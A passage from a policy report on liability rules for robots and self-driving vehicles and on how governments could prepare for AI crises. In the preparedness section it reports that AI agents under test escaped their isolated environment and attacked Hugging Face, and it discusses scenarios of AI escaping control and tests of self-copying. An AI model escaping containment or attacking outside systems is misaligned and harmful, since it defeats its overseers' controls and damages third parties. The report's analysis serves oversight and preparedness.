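The two laws also set different periods for keeping records. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to keep data on a machine's safety decisions for a year, while the AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. Perlo and colleagues call this contradictory, although a manufacturer can satisfy both by keeping everything for a year. The Commission's new requirements have to reflect the AI Act's article on logs, so the Commission could use them to set a single period. The Machinery Regulation also requires a five-year record of the safety software versions installed after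 sale. If a person sued 18 months after an accident, that record would show which version the robot was running, but the data on what the robot had detected might be gone.

### Who answers for a self-driving vehicle in Britain

Northern Ireland follows the EU's machinery rules under the Windsor Framework, its post-Brexit trade arrangement (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, memorandum, 2026). Great Britain has kept rules based on the 2006 directive. Its most important recent law on embodied AI covers only road vehicles.

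The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 transfers responsibility for driving from a person to a company. The government must authorise a vehicle before it may legally drive itself, and an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, must answer for how the vehicle drives. A person in the driving seat is generally not responsible for the driving while the system is on, but must take over when prompted. A licensed operator must oversee journeys made without such a person.

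Mondaq's *How Will The Transport Manager's Role Change When Fleets Become Automated?* gives an example that complicates this division. A self-driving lorry returns to its depot with mud over a sensor, nobody checks it, and on the next trip it fails to detect another vehicle. The authorised company is responsible for the driving, but investigators would probably also ask why the operator let the lorry leave.

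Self-driving vehicles must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. That is a higher standard than the average driver meets, because people are sometimes tired or distracted. In June, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) set out draft principles for judging whether a vehicle is safe enough. The principles describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and taking care around cyclists and children, and contain no numerical targets. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* supports that choice on behalf of the technology industry. A maximum crash rate would be easier to enforce, but nobody can measure the vehicles' crash rate until they have driven a long way.

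The lawyers Clinch and Chamberlayne point out in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport* that the draft principles do not expressly cover cyber resilience, data collection or monitoring. The government may cover these elsewhere. Parliament has yet to approve the principles, and the government aims to have the full system running in 2027.

A permit for driverless passenger services has been available since May 2026, but London's first robotaxi service, which Uber and the British company Wayve launched in September, did not use it. The cars have ordinary private hire licences, which legally require a human driver (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). The service therefore provides little evidence about how well the new permits work.

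Perlo and colleagues think naming a responsible company would be a useful precedent for other robots. They add that this step was probably easier for cars, because governments had regulated cars for a century. Home-care robots have no comparable system to build on.

### Federal and state rules in the United States

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates how companies build vehicles, while states decide who may operate them on their roads. NHTSA does not approve cars before sale. Instead, manufacturers certify that their cars meet federal standards, some of which require controls that only a human driver needs. Companies can apply for a temporary exemption to leave these out. Techdirt, a site hostile to Elon Musk, reports that Amazon's Zoox obtained one this summer and accuses Musk's Tesla of avoiding the process for its Cybercab. NHTSA began investigating the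 Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin.

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is revising its standards piece by piece. The Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) describes an October proposal to drop some manual-control requirements for driverless vehicles and set cyan as the standard colour for optional lamps that identify them. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the administration is working on a larger change, requirements for how driverless vehicles behave on the road. Existing federal standards mainly cover a vehicle's equipment and crash protection, not how well it drives.

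Congress is divided over how much power to leave to the states. The SELF DRIVE Act would set national safety standards, override state laws on driverless vehicles and allow cars without steering wheels, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). A House panel advanced a draft of the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that Debbie Dingell, the Democrat who had co-sponsored the bill, withdrew her support and voted against that draft.

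California has the most detailed state rules, which its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) revised in April 2026. Before offering a service, a manufacturer must test its vehicles with a safety driver and then without one. It must also submit a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the vehicle is safe for its intended use. The company must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and if emergency services close off an area, it must direct its vehicles to leave or avoid that area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The rules now also allow driverless heavy lorries.

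Other places are writing rules before driverless vehicles arrive. A Washington DC bill would cap the number of these vehicles at 800 across all companies, according to Fox 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028*. A cap limits congestion and how many drivers lose work at once, but does little to make each car safer.

### Robot standards and China's humanoid policy

Manufacturers also follow international technical standards, such as those from ISO, the international standards body. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots. ISO 13482 covers service robots, and recommends that a robot check its decisions with more than one type of sensor. In 2025 ISO experts began drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that have to keep their balance. It should address the emergency-stop problem. These standards are voluntary, but EU law presumes that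 a manufacturer who follows an officially recognised one meets the matching legal requirements, so many companies treat them as compulsory.

China began with industrial policy. In 2023 its industry ministry set goals for humanoid robots, including volume production by 2025 and a secure supply chain by 2027. In early 2026 a technical committee under the ministry published a framework of standards for humanoids and embodied AI, covering parts, computing, complete machines and their uses, with safety and ethics as one of six areas. The framework is mostly a plan for standards that experts still have to write, so it does not yet set limits on, for example, how much force a humanoid may use against a factory worker.

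Founders of leading robot companies sit on the committee. They know the machines well, but they have an interest in standards that suit their own designs. China's Civil Code already makes manufacturers liable for defective products and requires them to warn customers or recall the product if they find a defect after sale.

### A care robot injures a resident

Suppose a care home has a robot that helps residents stand up. One night the manufacturer sends an update that makes the robot lift slightly faster. The next morning the robot pulls a resident off balance, and she breaks her hip. She might have a claim against the manufacturer, the company that supplied the robot's AI model, or the care home.

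In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive covers products sold after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects that their own updates introduce. A person injured by a robot must show that it was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anybody was careless. If the manufacturer disobeys a court order to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The company that supplied the AI model can be liable too.

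This protection depends on when the care home received the robot. If that was in October 2026, the old rules apply, unless the update changed the robot so substantially that the law treats it as a new product. Courts have not yet decided whether making the robot lift faster would count as such a change. Each country's own law governs claims against the care home. In 2025, the Commission withdrew its proposed rules to help people prove fault in cases involving AI.

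The rules also depend on the robot's legal category. If the manufacturer sells it as a medical device for people with disabilities, it will have to meet both the AI Act's requirements and medical device law, because the July reform kept medical devices under both. The Machinery Regulation applies instead if the manufacturer sells much the same robot as a lifting machine.

In the UK, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 also makes manufacturers liable without proof of carelessness. But Parliament wrote the Act for goods, and it is unclear whether software sent over the internet counts as goods. The manufacturer also has a defence if the defect did not exist when it supplied the robot, and this robot became dangerous only months later. The resident might have to sue for negligence instead and show that the manufacturer tested the update badly or that the care home should have checked the robot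 before using it again. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, has been reviewing the 1987 Act.

She would have an easier claim if a self-driving taxi had hit her. Under a 2018 British law, the vehicle's insurer pays the victim first and then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault. In Germany, the "keeper" of a highly automated vehicle, roughly its owner, is liable without proof of fault. Perlo and colleagues object that the German rule overlooks the manufacturer, the software supplier and the operator, but it does give the victim one clear person to claim from.

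In the US, the answer depends on the state. The resident could argue that the update made the robot's design defective, but many states would require her to show that a safer design was feasible, which usually takes expert witnesses. Courts also disagree about when software counts as a product. Her contract with the care home might require her to take any claim against the home to private arbitration.

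A bill in Ohio would require companies that offer driverless rides to carry $1 million of insurance. In News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio lawmakers push to get ahead of driverless car regulations*, the attorney Mike Maillis objects that injured people might still have to prove a design flaw. He wants owners or manufacturers to be automatically liable. Automatic liability would make claims quicker, but companies would pass some of the cost on to passengers.

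### What driverless taxis show about staged approval

California lets a company do more as it proves itself, and this approach has produced the best evidence on how to approve embodied AI. Waymo claims that its driverless cars have 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). An independent analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled last year as it added cars.

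Average accident rates can hide the conditions in which automated vehicles are less safe. UA.News' *Uber launches Britain's first autonomous taxi service in London* cites University of Central Florida researchers who found that automated vehicles had five times as many accidents as human drivers at dawn and dusk, and twice as many when turning. Most of their crash data came from testing before the large taxi services existed, so the gap may have narrowed.

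Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so it takes far more driving to show that self-driving cars reduce them, and the evidence on injuries is stronger. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven on American roads. At that rate, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would still have about a 5% chance of covering 250 million miles without a death. A company's cars would therefore need to drive at least that far without a death for it to be reasonably sure that they were safer on this measure. After a major software update, those miles would be weaker evidence.

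Waymo's trouble on freeways shows what else a regulator has to watch.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Waymo starts driverless freeway rides in California |
| May 2026 | It pauses them because cars have driven into construction zones |
| June 2026 | It recalls nearly 3,900 vehicles to correct the software |
| July 2026 | Freeway rides resume |
| 5 November 2026 | Three cars enter a closed construction zone near Burlingame |
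| 6 November 2026 | Another car tries to pass police who are slowing traffic |
| 11 November 2026 | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways |

The DMV called Waymo's robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. If so, they would not have affected its injury figures, which is a good reason for regulators to collect reports of near misses as well as crashes.

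The DMV did not restrict Waymo's city service. Its April rules allow it to restrict a company by place, speed, weather or fleet size, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. In 2023, it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a General Motors company, after one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian and the DMV accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise never recovered, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis a year later. Cruise's conduct was much worse than Waymo's, but the power to impose narrower restrictions makes it easier for a regulator to act before anyone gets hurt.

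California's system also failed in one respect. Waymo returned to freeways in July with a fix that did not work well enough. The DMV now wants evidence that the cars can detect construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban. It should have required that evidence in July.

Care robots will be harder to approve in stages than self-driving taxis. Waymo's fleet drives millions of miles a month on streets with lane markings and traffic laws. A few hundred robots in care homes would produce little data, and each home is different.

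### Certificates, recorders and insurance

Perlo and colleagues want governments to require safety evaluations and certificates before the public use of embodied AI. They doubt that existing consumer-safety laboratories, which test materials and locks, could do this work. A certificate for a robot that receives updates also has to specify what may change without a new test. American regulators already approve manufacturers' plans for future changes to medical devices that use AI. A care robot's plan might allow better speech recognition without another test, but require one before the robot can lift faster.

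Certificates can also limit where a robot works. A robot might begin in a care home's laundry, move to the corridors after six months without a serious incident, and enter bedrooms only after that. The US requires most drones to broadcast their identity and location, and a similar rule for robots in public places would help people find out whose machine had filmed or hurt them.

Recorders and incident reports matter most when a manufacturer sends an update. Suppose an update causes one injury per 1,000 days of robot use, and the manufacturer first tries it on 20 robots for two weeks. The chance of seeing an injury in those 280 robot-days is only about 24%. If near misses, such as a resident stumbling without falling, are 30 times as common as injuries, the trial should produce about eight. This invented example suggests that a small trial is useful only if the robots record near misses and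 someone reads the reports.

Compulsory insurance would ensure that victims are paid even if a small robot maker went bankrupt. If each care robot had a 1-in-2,000 chance of injuring someone in a year, and the average claim was £200,000, the expected cost would be £100 per robot a year. An insurer that thought the risk might be ten times higher would charge far more, or refuse cover. Software updates make the risk harder to insure, because one bad update could injure people in hundreds of homes on the same morning, whereas human drivers make their mistakes separately. Good incident data would lower premiums for safer machines.

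### Would early rules freeze a young industry?

Many people in the industry worry that governments will write today's designs into law, as happened with American vehicle standards. Officials wrote those standards for cars with human drivers, and decades later companies still need exemptions to leave out a steering wheel. Perlo and colleagues add that uncertainty about how courts will treat autonomous machines could deter manufacturers from selling useful ones.

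This is a strong argument against rules that specify parts, but a weaker one against rules that specify results. A rule that a robot must not crush a person's hand applies to any design, while a rule that it must have a red button on its chest does not. Some companies want more rules. An industry group that represents Waymo has pushed for the SELF DRIVE Act, partly because one national law would be easier to follow than many state laws.

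Requiring strict certification for every home robot now could do harm, because few reliable tests exist and a bad test would favor robots that are good at passing it over robots that are safe. Governments could start by requiring records, incident reports and insurance, and require certificates first for robots that lift or hold people. They also need to decide which regulator oversees home robots.

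## Are governments able to respond in time?

Governments can respond to a sudden shock within weeks if they already have the staff, data, payment systems and legal powers. On 20 March 2020, as Covid-19 closed businesses, the British government promised to pay most of the wages of workers who would otherwise have been laid off. Employers could claim the money from 20 April, because the tax authority already received pay details for nearly every employee. The US Congress also wanted to replace lost wages that spring, but many state unemployment offices ran on old software that couldn't easily calculate a percentage of each person's previous pay. Congress instead added a flat $600 a week to unemployment benefits, so many people received more than they had earned at work.

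HMRC had built its payroll system to collect tax, and no emergency plan had called for it, but it turned out to be the government's most useful emergency tool.

### Abilities that outlast a forecast

Capability-based planning, which defence and homeland security planners have used for decades, aims to build general abilities. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They object to the usual method, in which officials rank dangers by likelihood and harm and prepare for those at the top of the list. A flu pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not allow for a virus that people could spread without symptoms.

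AI fits the ranking method even less well. The assessment behind Britain's register leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. It also leaves out any risk that officials expect to occur less than once in 100,000 years, a judgement they would have to make for AI without any record of past AI disasters.

Mengesha and colleagues define an ability as an action a government can take, paired with its target. For example, "contain" paired with "deployment" means being able to stop a system that people are already using, while "contain" paired with "compute" means being able to cut off the computers it runs on. They list 65 such pairs, with actions that include detecting a problem, checking what a company reports, repairing damage, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries.

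They then test the abilities against invented crises of four types: AI that escapes human control, people who use AI to seize power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each type, they ask three yes-or-no questions and look for a crisis to fit each of the eight combinations of answers. For cyberattacks, they ask whether somebody intended the harm, whether a few actors or many have the capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. This helps keep planners from imagining the same disaster repeatedly. Of the 15 scenarios behind a similar American list in the 2000s, 12 were about terrorism, which skewed the list.

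For each ability in each crisis, the researchers judge whether it would help, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also rate how much good and how much damage the ability would do. A minister can then choose a rule for setting priorities, which could favour abilities that help in the most crises without serious side effects or abilities that have no substitute in the worst crises.

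Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule for ranking government abilities, so ministers who disagree about the odds of disaster could still agree to start there. The exception was a rule that counts only abilities that change the course of a crisis. Mobilising institutions did so in 4% of the scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a deployed system. Coordination seems to help in almost every scenario but rarely ends a crisis by itself.

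These results are provisional because the team did its own ratings and covered only 13 of the 65 abilities, rating each at most twice. The method also assumes a competent government and does not show when to spend the money. The most worrying finding is that some scenarios in which AI escapes control required 12 of the 13 rated abilities at once. If that is right, a country with half of them might have almost no protection in those scenarios.

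Mass unemployment is not among the four types of crisis, but the same reasoning works for it.

| Ability | Mass layoffs | Failure of a widely used AI service | Flu pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained reserve staff | Process extra benefit claims | Do work that software did | Cover for sick colleagues |
| A system that can pay every adult | Reaches people who don't qualify for benefits | Replaces payments that fail | Supports people who must stay at home |
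| Practice at working without AI | Little use | Keeps offices and hospitals open | Little use |
| Contacts at large companies | Earlier warning of cuts | Quick access to the supplier's engineers | Faster orders for medicines |

### Two shocks in one month

Suppose a price cut leads thousands of firms to replace staff with the same AI service, and unemployment benefit claims rise from 10,000 to 15,000 a day for four weeks. In the first week, a faulty update takes the service down for five working days. Such a failure is plausible. In July 2024, one bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, forcing airlines and hospitals to cancel flights and appointments.

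The two shocks make each other worse. Firms that have just dismissed their clerks have few people left who can do the work by hand. The benefits agency also uses the AI service to draft decisions, and each of its 500 staff can decide 24 claims a day with it but only eight without it.

| Invented figures | 500 staff | 500 staff and 250 trained reserves |
|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed claims after the week without AI | 55,000 | 45,000 |
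| Unprocessed claims after four weeks | 100,000 | None |
| Further time needed to clear them | Ten weeks | None |

The reserve staff make little difference while the software is down. Once it is working again, each of them can decide 24 claims a day, and without them the agency would keep falling behind. The agency could recruit them from other departments, but it would have to train them before the crisis.

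CNAS groups what a government needs in such a month into three capacities: situational awareness, agile policymaking and incident response.

Situational awareness means knowing what is happening and what it implies. Officials would need to learn about the layoffs quickly, which is difficult with current statistics, and find out which hospitals, banks and agencies depend on the failed service. Few governments could list them today. CNAS wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's technical centre for AI, to lead on AI risks across agencies. It also recommends legal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies and a plan, prepared in advance, to require testing and information-sharing if voluntary cooperation is not enough.

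A government may learn of an AI incident very late even when the company involved cooperates. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It told the public the next day, eight days after the attack ended.

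Reporting deadlines would not have helped much. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares several. California gives developers 24 hours when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches. These deadlines generally run from when the developer realises what has happened, so a company that takes a week to trace an attack to its own model can still report on time.

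Agile policymaking means being able to change the rules quickly. In our example, the agency would want to suspend deadlines that claimants miss because its systems are down, and perhaps pay an advance to anyone whose claim looks plausible. Officials can draft those measures years in advance, and CNAS recommends this kind of contingency planning for AI risks. British ministers can also make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. The Act covers disruption to health services, communications and the supply of money, so a bad enough outage would count as an emergency. Layoffs alone probably would not, because unemployment is not on the Act's list of harms.

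Incident response means containing the damage and restoring services. CNAS recommends regular exercises that include government, companies and non-profits, and a proper review after each real incident. An exercise might reveal that an agency's backup contractor uses the same AI model under a different brand name. Practice would not solve every problem. If a service runs on servers in Virginia, a British minister can ask the company to restart them but cannot do it directly.

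In most countries, different ministries would handle the two halves of this crisis, the layoffs and the outage.

### How four governments compare

| | UK | US | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible body | Cabinet committee on AI; Cabinet Office for emergencies | Super Intelligence Force; CAISI for testing | Cyberspace Administration for AI services; local governments for emergencies | AI Office; national governments |
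| Money | £415 million for AI-related security in the October Budget | Few published details | Mostly local budgets | About €7 billion of new public money, to build AI |
| Legal powers | Emergency regulations; model testing by agreement | Voluntary federal accord; binding reporting laws in some states | Compulsory assessment before release; emergency law | Binding AI Act |
| Emergency plan | General resilience plan | Playbooks for cyber incidents | AI security in the national plan since 2025 | National plans; AGI preparedness report proposed |
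| Main gap | No clear owner for AI crisis abilities | No general federal duty to report incidents | Little compulsory testing for catastrophic risks | Scattered responsibility, slow decisions on money |

No government leads in every area. China has most formally included AI in its emergency planning, Britain has put new money into security, and the EU has the broadest AI law. The US has most of the leading developers and has so far asked them to regulate themselves.

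### Britain: money without an owner

The October Budget put most of its new security money into biology and cyber defence. HM Treasury lists £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, of which £100 million pays for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. Another £70 million goes to a centre that will search for weaknesses in the computer systems of critical infrastructure, and £60 million to a "National Cyber Shield". With the £120 million for the AI Security Institute, the total is £415 million.

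Some of this money builds lasting abilities, such as better disease monitoring, which would help against both natural and engineered outbreaks. But OpenAI and Anthropic are to supply the new laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The government also tests those companies' models for danger, and it would find it harder to be blunt with a supplier that a flagship laboratory depends on. The credits also do nothing for resilience if either company's service fails.

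The Budget does less to prepare for a wave of layoffs. It funds research on AI's effect on jobs and gives £30 million to local AI partnerships between councils, colleges and employers, partly to teach workers AI skills. None of this money would pay for processing more benefit claims.

Britain's Cabinet Office ran a National Capabilities Assessment in 2026 that covered all 23 of the government's response capabilities, and for the first time a separate team looked for flaws in it. However, Mengesha and colleagues point out that the national risk register treats AI as a chronic risk, a slow pressure that makes other dangers worse, so AI gets no emergency planning of its own there. They also found that no department is responsible for working out which capabilities an AI crisis would require. They published in August, before Burnham announced his Cabinet committee on AI, which could now assign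 that responsibility.

Researchers at Chatham House, the London think tank, found that governments built networks of crisis contacts during the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and Covid-19, but needed them in place beforehand. They recommend starting with two cheap steps, naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking which people in AI companies, large users and allied governments would answer a call.

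### The United States: a force and a one-page accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the agreement's four layers. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and for unauthorised access to other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks again, and a board committee receives the findings and makes sure the problems are fixed.

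The layers are sensible, and outside evaluation of safeguards would be a real gain if it is thorough. But the accord is one page long and voluntary, each company can choose its own auditor, and the government has not set a single testing method. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, though Congress might later turn its terms into law. Trump described it as "morally binding". The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) contrasts the accord with a June order that set up a voluntary government review of powerful models before release.

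Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, it will examine risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, water and emergency services. It has 120 days to report to Trump, which means by 1 February 2027 if the count began with the announcement on 4 October. Under its charter, the force will reportedly also consider whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about breaches and hacking incidents. Such a requirement would close the largest gap in the American column of the table.

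STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), which relays Reuters, reports that the force will look for ways to improve the government's response under existing legal authorities. Using existing authorities is quicker than waiting for Congress, but the force cannot give itself new powers. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told CNN that the initiative has no durable strategy backed by Congress. A later president could abolish it without Congress's approval.

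The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), by Bracewell, another law firm, describes the task force's work as coordinating investigations and prosecutions and acting as the department's contact with the main task force. Mengesha and colleagues would put this sort of coordination first. Whether two coordinating bodies work better than one will depend on who may give orders in a crisis, which neither the accord nor the announcements settle.

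Workers have little role in this effort. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the groups that the force will consult: consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Trade unions are not on the list. In Mint, the economists Glenn Hubbard and Luke Pardue propose that the force also coordinate the economic transition, modelled on the Committee for Economic Development, which planned for the return to a peacetime economy after the Second World War. One advantage is that a single body would see both halves of the crisis described above. But an intelligence director is an odd choice to run a retraining programme, and the Labor Department would have to do most of the work anyway.

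### China: AI beside earthquakes

China placed AI incidents in its main emergency plan earlier and more formally than the others. Zhang and colleagues report that the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" as a danger to monitor and prevent, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that the country needed early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

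China's emergency law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery. In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, applied the same phases to generative AI. Its guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic monitoring of model inputs and outputs. Provincial officials who have handled floods already know how the four phases work.

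In China, providers of public-facing AI that could influence opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. The weakness is that these assessments mostly cover political content, discrimination, privacy and reliability. Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators also require tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and make developers commit in advance to what they will do when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. Seventeen Chinese companies have signed voluntary safety commitments. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or mount cyberattacks, but has not published the results.

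A written plan also shows little about how well a government will carry it out. After the 2003 SARS outbreak, China built a national system for reporting unusual infections, but officials in Wuhan were still slow to report the new coronavirus in late 2019 and reprimanded doctors who warned colleagues about it. The October employment plan relies mostly on encouragement. It is separate from the emergency plan, so China too would handle mass layoffs and an AI failure through different channels.

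### The European Union: a report before a plan

Negele and colleagues judged in December 2025 that Europe was not ready for a rapid arrival of AGI. In their view, the EU AI Office has fewer resources and a less focused mandate than Britain's AI Security Institute, and responsibility for AI strategy is spread across several parts of the Commission and the member states. The EU can pass AI regulation by qualified majority, but tax and budget measures need every government's consent. When Hungary vetoed €18 billion of aid for Ukraine in 2022, the other member states had to find another way to fund it.

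Researchers from RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, recommend that the Commission's president order an AGI Preparedness Report. An independent, politically senior author would lead a small team, deliver the report within six months and present it to heads of government. It would cover dependence on foreign AI, support for displaced workers, the loss of tax revenue from wages, and when to switch to faster decision-making. They suggest signals for that switch, including models that work alone on month-long tasks and evidence of widespread disruption to jobs.

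Negele and colleagues propose taking six months to write a report modelled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. That may seem slow when governments need to respond quickly, and a year after Draghi's report appeared, the EU had fully carried out only 43 of its 383 recommendations. Negele and colleagues reply that mistakes would be expensive. Europe might spend hundreds of billions of euros on data centres just before the technology changes direction, and it may get few chances to correct itself.

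Their argument works well for data centres but less well for emergency measures. Naming a lead official or holding an exercise costs little and doesn't commit anyone to a view about AGI. The Commission could do both while the report's author was still hiring staff.

### What a small state can do

Ireland cannot inspect the world's leading AI models by itself, and it has no large AI developer of its own to regulate. In *Artificial Intelligence in Service of Society* (2026), the National Economic and Social Council (NESC), which advises the government, considers what Ireland can still do. NESC recommends building foresight and scenario planning into the normal policy cycle, with continuous monitoring so that officials can correct a policy before it becomes entrenched. It also recommends treating AI literacy as national infrastructure, so that a nurse or a manager can tell when an AI system's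 output is wrong.

The council's most distinctive proposal is that citizens should debate which values to protect and where to draw red lines. In Ireland, a Citizens' Assembly of 99 members considered abortion before the 2018 referendum, and its recommendations shaped the question that voters decided. A similar assembly on AI could settle, before a crisis, whether people would accept automated decisions on benefits if the alternative were a ten-week wait.

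Foresight alone does not keep services running when computer systems fail. In May 2021, criminals who had been inside the computer systems of Ireland's health service for eight weeks attacked it with ransomware. The service shut down its computers nationwide, hospitals went back to pen and paper, and full recovery took about four months. Staff who can work on paper are useful whether a criminal gang, a bad update or an AI supplier's bankruptcy causes the outage, and a small country can train them as well as a large one can.

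Small states can also share the work of understanding the technology. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) comes from 40 scientists, including some from the US, China and Russia, who serve in a personal capacity. The General Assembly created the panel in 2025 to record where scientists agree and disagree, and told it not to prescribe policy. The panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. It cites an estimate that 75% of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers is in the United States and 15% is in China.

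With a shared assessment, a health ministry in Dublin or Nairobi does not have to judge companies' claims alone. A shared assessment is also harder for a rival government to dismiss as propaganda. The panel cannot warn anyone of an attack in progress, because it publishes reports and thematic briefs and has no power to inspect companies. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that allies also exchange libraries of crisis scenarios, which they can share freely because the scenarios contain no secret intelligence.

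### Staff, skills and the danger of a rush

Governments need capable staff for their laws and committees to achieve much. Forethought recommends that the US government catch up with the private sector in using AI by hiring technical staff, simplifying the purchase of AI and cloud services, and modernising its data systems. Regulators who can't run a model properly would struggle to judge whether a company's safety test was fair.

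Forethought also thinks outsiders should prepare for the government to fail. In one scenario, "state capacity collapse", the federal government becomes largely ineffective, and other countries or private bodies have to take over some of its functions. In another, the government neglects AI until a crisis and then adopts it in a hurry. To make this second scenario less dangerous, Forethought proposes "emergency teams" of AI experts who could join the government at short notice.

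The repair of HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, is a precedent. Only six people enrolled on the day it opened in October 2013. A small group of engineers, several from Silicon Valley, joined the contractors and had the site working for most users within about two months. But they were repairing an ordinary website, and two months would be too long for the benefits agency in our example. A team that had already passed security checks and learned the benefit rules could start immediately.

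Hasty adoption can do lasting harm even without advanced AI. From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme called Robodebt to compare benefit claimants' reported income with their annual tax records, assuming they had earned the same amount every fortnight. Someone who had worked for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half could therefore appear to owe money. Claimants had to prove the calculation wrong. The government unlawfully demanded about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people, although it had received legal advice before the scheme started that the method might not be lawful.

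### A faster state that is harder to check

More AI in government would speed up its response, but could also make officials less accountable for it. Staff limit the power of those they work for partly because some object, leak or resign. A minister who can process a million cases with software and fifty loyal officials has fewer people to persuade. The UN panel warns that concentrating AI in a few firms and countries could help authoritarian rulers and weaken democratic accountability. Forethought adds that a badly chosen system might let outsiders subvert the government that uses it.

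Keeping government slow does not solve this, since companies and other states would gain power anyway. Forethought argues that democratic oversight has to keep up as well. That would mean giving auditors, courts and parliamentary committees the tools and staff to examine automated decisions. In the Robodebt case, an auditor could have found the fault in the first months by checking a few hundred cases by hand.

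Emergency powers need an end date. British emergency regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. Setting an end date for software is harder. If a benefits agency adopted an AI system in the first week of a crisis and let its reserve staff go once the backlog had cleared, Parliament could withdraw the legal permission, but the agency would no longer have enough people to do the work without the system.
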